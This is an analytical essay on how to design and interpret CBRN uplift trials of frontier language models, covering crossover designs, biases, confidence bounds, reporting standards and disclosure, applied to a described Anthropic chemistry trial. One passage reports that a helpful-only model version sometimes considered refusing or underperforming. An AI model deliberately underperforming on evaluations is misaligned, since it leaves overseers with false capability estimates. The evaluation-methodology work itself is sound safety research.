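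Switching participants between conditions suits short, unrelated tasks much better than eight weeks of laboratory work. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the drug to leave the body before they switch people over, but knowledge doesn't fade on a predictable schedule.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that switched people between conditions in one direction only. Participants with a little scientific training wrote plans for simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

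| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans with a search engine | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plans with a search engine | Absent |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | Absent |

The design measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative uplift" is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch, measured by comparing all the first-day plans. "Revisionist uplift" is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's two versions. Nobody moves from the model back to the search engine, so nothing participants learn from the model can affect the control results.

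The weakness is that nobody revised a plan without the model. Suppose the crossover group's average score rose from 40 to 52, but a second day with a search engine would have raised it to 47. The model would then have added 5 points, not 12. Bringing the control-only group back for a second day would fix this.

Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can give expert-quality instructions without adding much if people do nearly as well with a search engine. The study defines uplift relative to public tools such as web search, so it can't show what the model adds beyond the AI that people already have.

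### Which way each choice moves the result

Published trials have mostly randomised access to AI rather than the deadline, the training or the model version, so there is little evidence for many of these directions.

| Choice | Usual effect on measured uplift | When this reverses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the control arm fewer tools | Raises it | The missing tool would have misled people or wasted their time | Reasoning, and small groups in Anthropic's protocol trial |
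| Let AI use slip into the control arm | Lowers it | AI makes people do worse, so the measured loss shrinks | Reasoning; one productivity experiment measured how often it happens |
| Block human help in both arms | Raises it | People with AI would have gained more from that help | Reasoning |
| Remove the model's safeguards | Raises it | The version without refusals makes more errors | Reasoning; OpenAI's two groups also differed in expertise |
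| Offer several models | Raises it | Conflicting answers waste time, or people pick a weaker model | Reasoning and interviews by McCaslin and colleagues |
| Update the model during the trial | Raises it | The update adds refusals | Reasoning and one practitioner's report |
| Allow more time | Raises the difference, lowers the ratio | The difference shrinks once much of the control arm has finished | Reasoning, and finishing times in the Active Site trial |
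| Train both arms to use AI | Raises it | The course improves web searching more than AI use | Reasoning and practitioners' reports |
| Train only the treatment arm | Raises it further | The course teaches people to reject good answers | Reasoning |
| Recruit experts instead of novices | No fixed direction | Not applicable | Conflicting comparisons across studies |

The evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI is mixed. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, whereas in Meta's study novices seemed to gain and experts didn't. None of these effects was clearly different from zero. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that state programmes may gain relatively little because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain could matter more when combined with their staff and equipment. It sensibly recommends reporting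 uplift separately for each relevant group of users, but a trial large enough to measure uplift in one group will usually be too small to compare several.

### A procedure for reading a result

A reader can judge someone else's result in four steps:

1. Write down exactly what people in each arm could use, including the version of the model.
2. List what else differed between the arms, such as training, working time, software or dropout.
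3. Name the decision, list where the trial's conditions depart from it, and judge whether each departure raises or lowers the measured uplift.
4. If every departure lowers it, treat the result as a lower bound. If every departure raises it, treat it as an upper bound. If the directions conflict or are unknown, it is neither.

The first step catches more errors than one might expect. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives average protocol scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model. The gap of 0.41 is not uplift, because the higher score belongs to the model working alone rather than to people using it.

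The second and third steps are meant to find different problems. If only the treatment arm has well-designed software, the trial can't separate the software's effect from the model's. If both arms have too little time, the comparison is fair but may not apply to an attacker willing to spend longer.

The bounds from the wide and narrow comparisons are correct but too weak to help much with a decision. The wide result of 18 points is an upper bound on what releasing the safeguarded model would add for people who already have the open-weight model, but the actual effect is 1 point. The narrow result of 1 point is a lower bound on what the helpful-only model adds to the web, but the actual effect is 10 points.

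Bounds also have to allow for chance. Suppose a trial measures an uplift of 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 14. The result supports a claim of at least about 2 points, not 8, if every departure lowers the measured uplift, and at most about 14 if every departure raises it.

A developer arguing that a model adds little risk needs an upper bound on uplift. A trial that finds no significant uplift doesn't provide one if its participants were untrained, short of time or facing safeguards that could fail. In any of these cases, real-world uplift could exceed even the top of the trial's confidence interval.

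### Applying it to Anthropic's chemistry trial

Anthropic released one underlying model in June 2026 in two forms: Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. In the system card's chemistry trial, participants worked independently on a task involving a novel chemical agent. For someone judging the release of Fable 5, its details compare as follows:

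| Detail | What the card gives | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An earlier helpful-only version | Raises it, because Fable 5 has filters for chemistry |
| Control arm | Internet only | Raises it, because people already have other AI models |
| Participants | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three without | Probably raises it compared with less trained users |
| Web access for people with the model | **Not given for this trial** | Lowers it if they had none |
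| Method of assignment | **Not given** | Unknown |
| Time allowed | **Not given** | Unknown |
| Training in AI use | **Not given** | Lowers it if they had little practice |
| AI use in the control arm | **Not given** | Lowers it if it happened |
| Grading | External experts; **whether they knew the groups is not given** | Unknown |
| Scores and uncertainty | **Not given** | No figure to interpret |

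The entry for participants relies on Anthropic's own observation that the model performed better for users with more scientific expertise. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming, which would lower uplift slightly. Anthropic didn't directly compare this version with the final model.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the "significant uplift" it reports is statistically significant. With groups of seven and three, there are 21 possible pairs with one person from each group. The result would be significant at the 5% level on a standard rank test only if the person with the model scored higher in at least 20 of those pairs.

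As an estimate of the uplift from releasing Fable 5, a figure from this trial would probably be too high, because most of the identifiable departures from the appropriate conditions raise the measured uplift. The helpful-only model and the internet-only control are both appropriate for estimating how much AI could help practised users if the safeguards failed, but the figure might be too low if the chemists had little time or practice. Too much information is missing to treat the figure as a firm upper bound in the first case or a firm lower bound in the second.

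The card also describes a biological "uplift trial" with five teams of three, each including a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. The card mentions no control arm, so the procedure stops at its first step. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but this is their opinion of how much the model helped, not a measured difference.

### What the reporting standards ask for

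Two proposed standards would fill most of the gaps in Anthropic's account. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials of AI in any field.

| Subject | STREAM's provisional advice | The 33 guidelines |
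|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain how researchers chose it and whether they consulted experts | Choose one main outcome in advance, and state how AI might help or fail |
| Participants | Describe recruitment and background, and define terms such as "novice" | Also measure skill with AI before assignment |
| Control arm | Report precautions against rule-breaking and any notable breaches | Justify the control condition, and give both arms the same interface apart from the AI |
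| AI | List the models, safeguards, extra tools and training | Also record versions, settings and actual use |
| Analysis | State what the sample is too small to show | Give effect sizes with confidence intervals, and put the intention-to-treat result first |
| Openness | Disclose as much about the task as safety allows | Register the plan in advance, and share data, materials and code |

Neither standard prescribes one control condition for every trial, so the wide and narrow comparisons could both comply. Readers would still be able to see why their results differed.

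The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. For the Active Site trial, it would read roughly as follows: among 153 novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, assignment to mid-2025 AI models changed the success rate by −1.4 percentage points (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the web alone, over eight weeks. Filling in the same template for Anthropic's chemistry trial would leave the effect size, its uncertainty and the time period blank.

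To reduce false alarms, one guideline recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, but this fits misuse trials poorly. In the hypothetical trial, it would raise the number of people needed in each arm from about 200 to about 330. Anthropic's chemistry trial could not have met the threshold on a two-sided rank test even if everyone with the model had outscored everyone without it. Where missing a real effect is the worse error, a developer should instead decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and then, as the guidelines allow, test whether the data can rule out more.

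Both standards are provisional. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research, and following them is a lot of work for a company with a few weeks before a release. Their creators considered a reduced version but rejected it because strength in one area can't make up for a serious gap in another. That is true of a study's validity, but a partial report that gives the conditions, hours and scores is still more useful to a reader than no report.

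### Disclosure and security

Full openness can conflict with safety. The guidelines recommend putting participant data and study materials in public repositories, but in a weapons trial those materials could include successful plans and the prompts that produced them. Even a breakdown of results by stage could show an attacker where a model helps most. Commercial secrecy also limits publication. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be made public for commercial or security reasons.

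McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Paskov and colleagues recommend giving different audiences different levels of detail, and one of their interviewees proposed advisory boards to review the hazards. These arrangements work only if the outside body has enough access and expertise to find problems. Its statement should list what it checked, because readers cannot tell from a general endorsement whether anyone examined the control arm.

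Most of the details missing from the account of Anthropic's chemistry trial don't seem to need such protection. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of hours, the method of assignment, the training or the rules for the control arm. An overall score for each group might be more sensitive, but Anthropic published comparable figures for its protocol trial. The card also lists the stages of an attack at which the biological teams felt the model helped most and least, which is arguably more sensitive than how long the chemists had to work.
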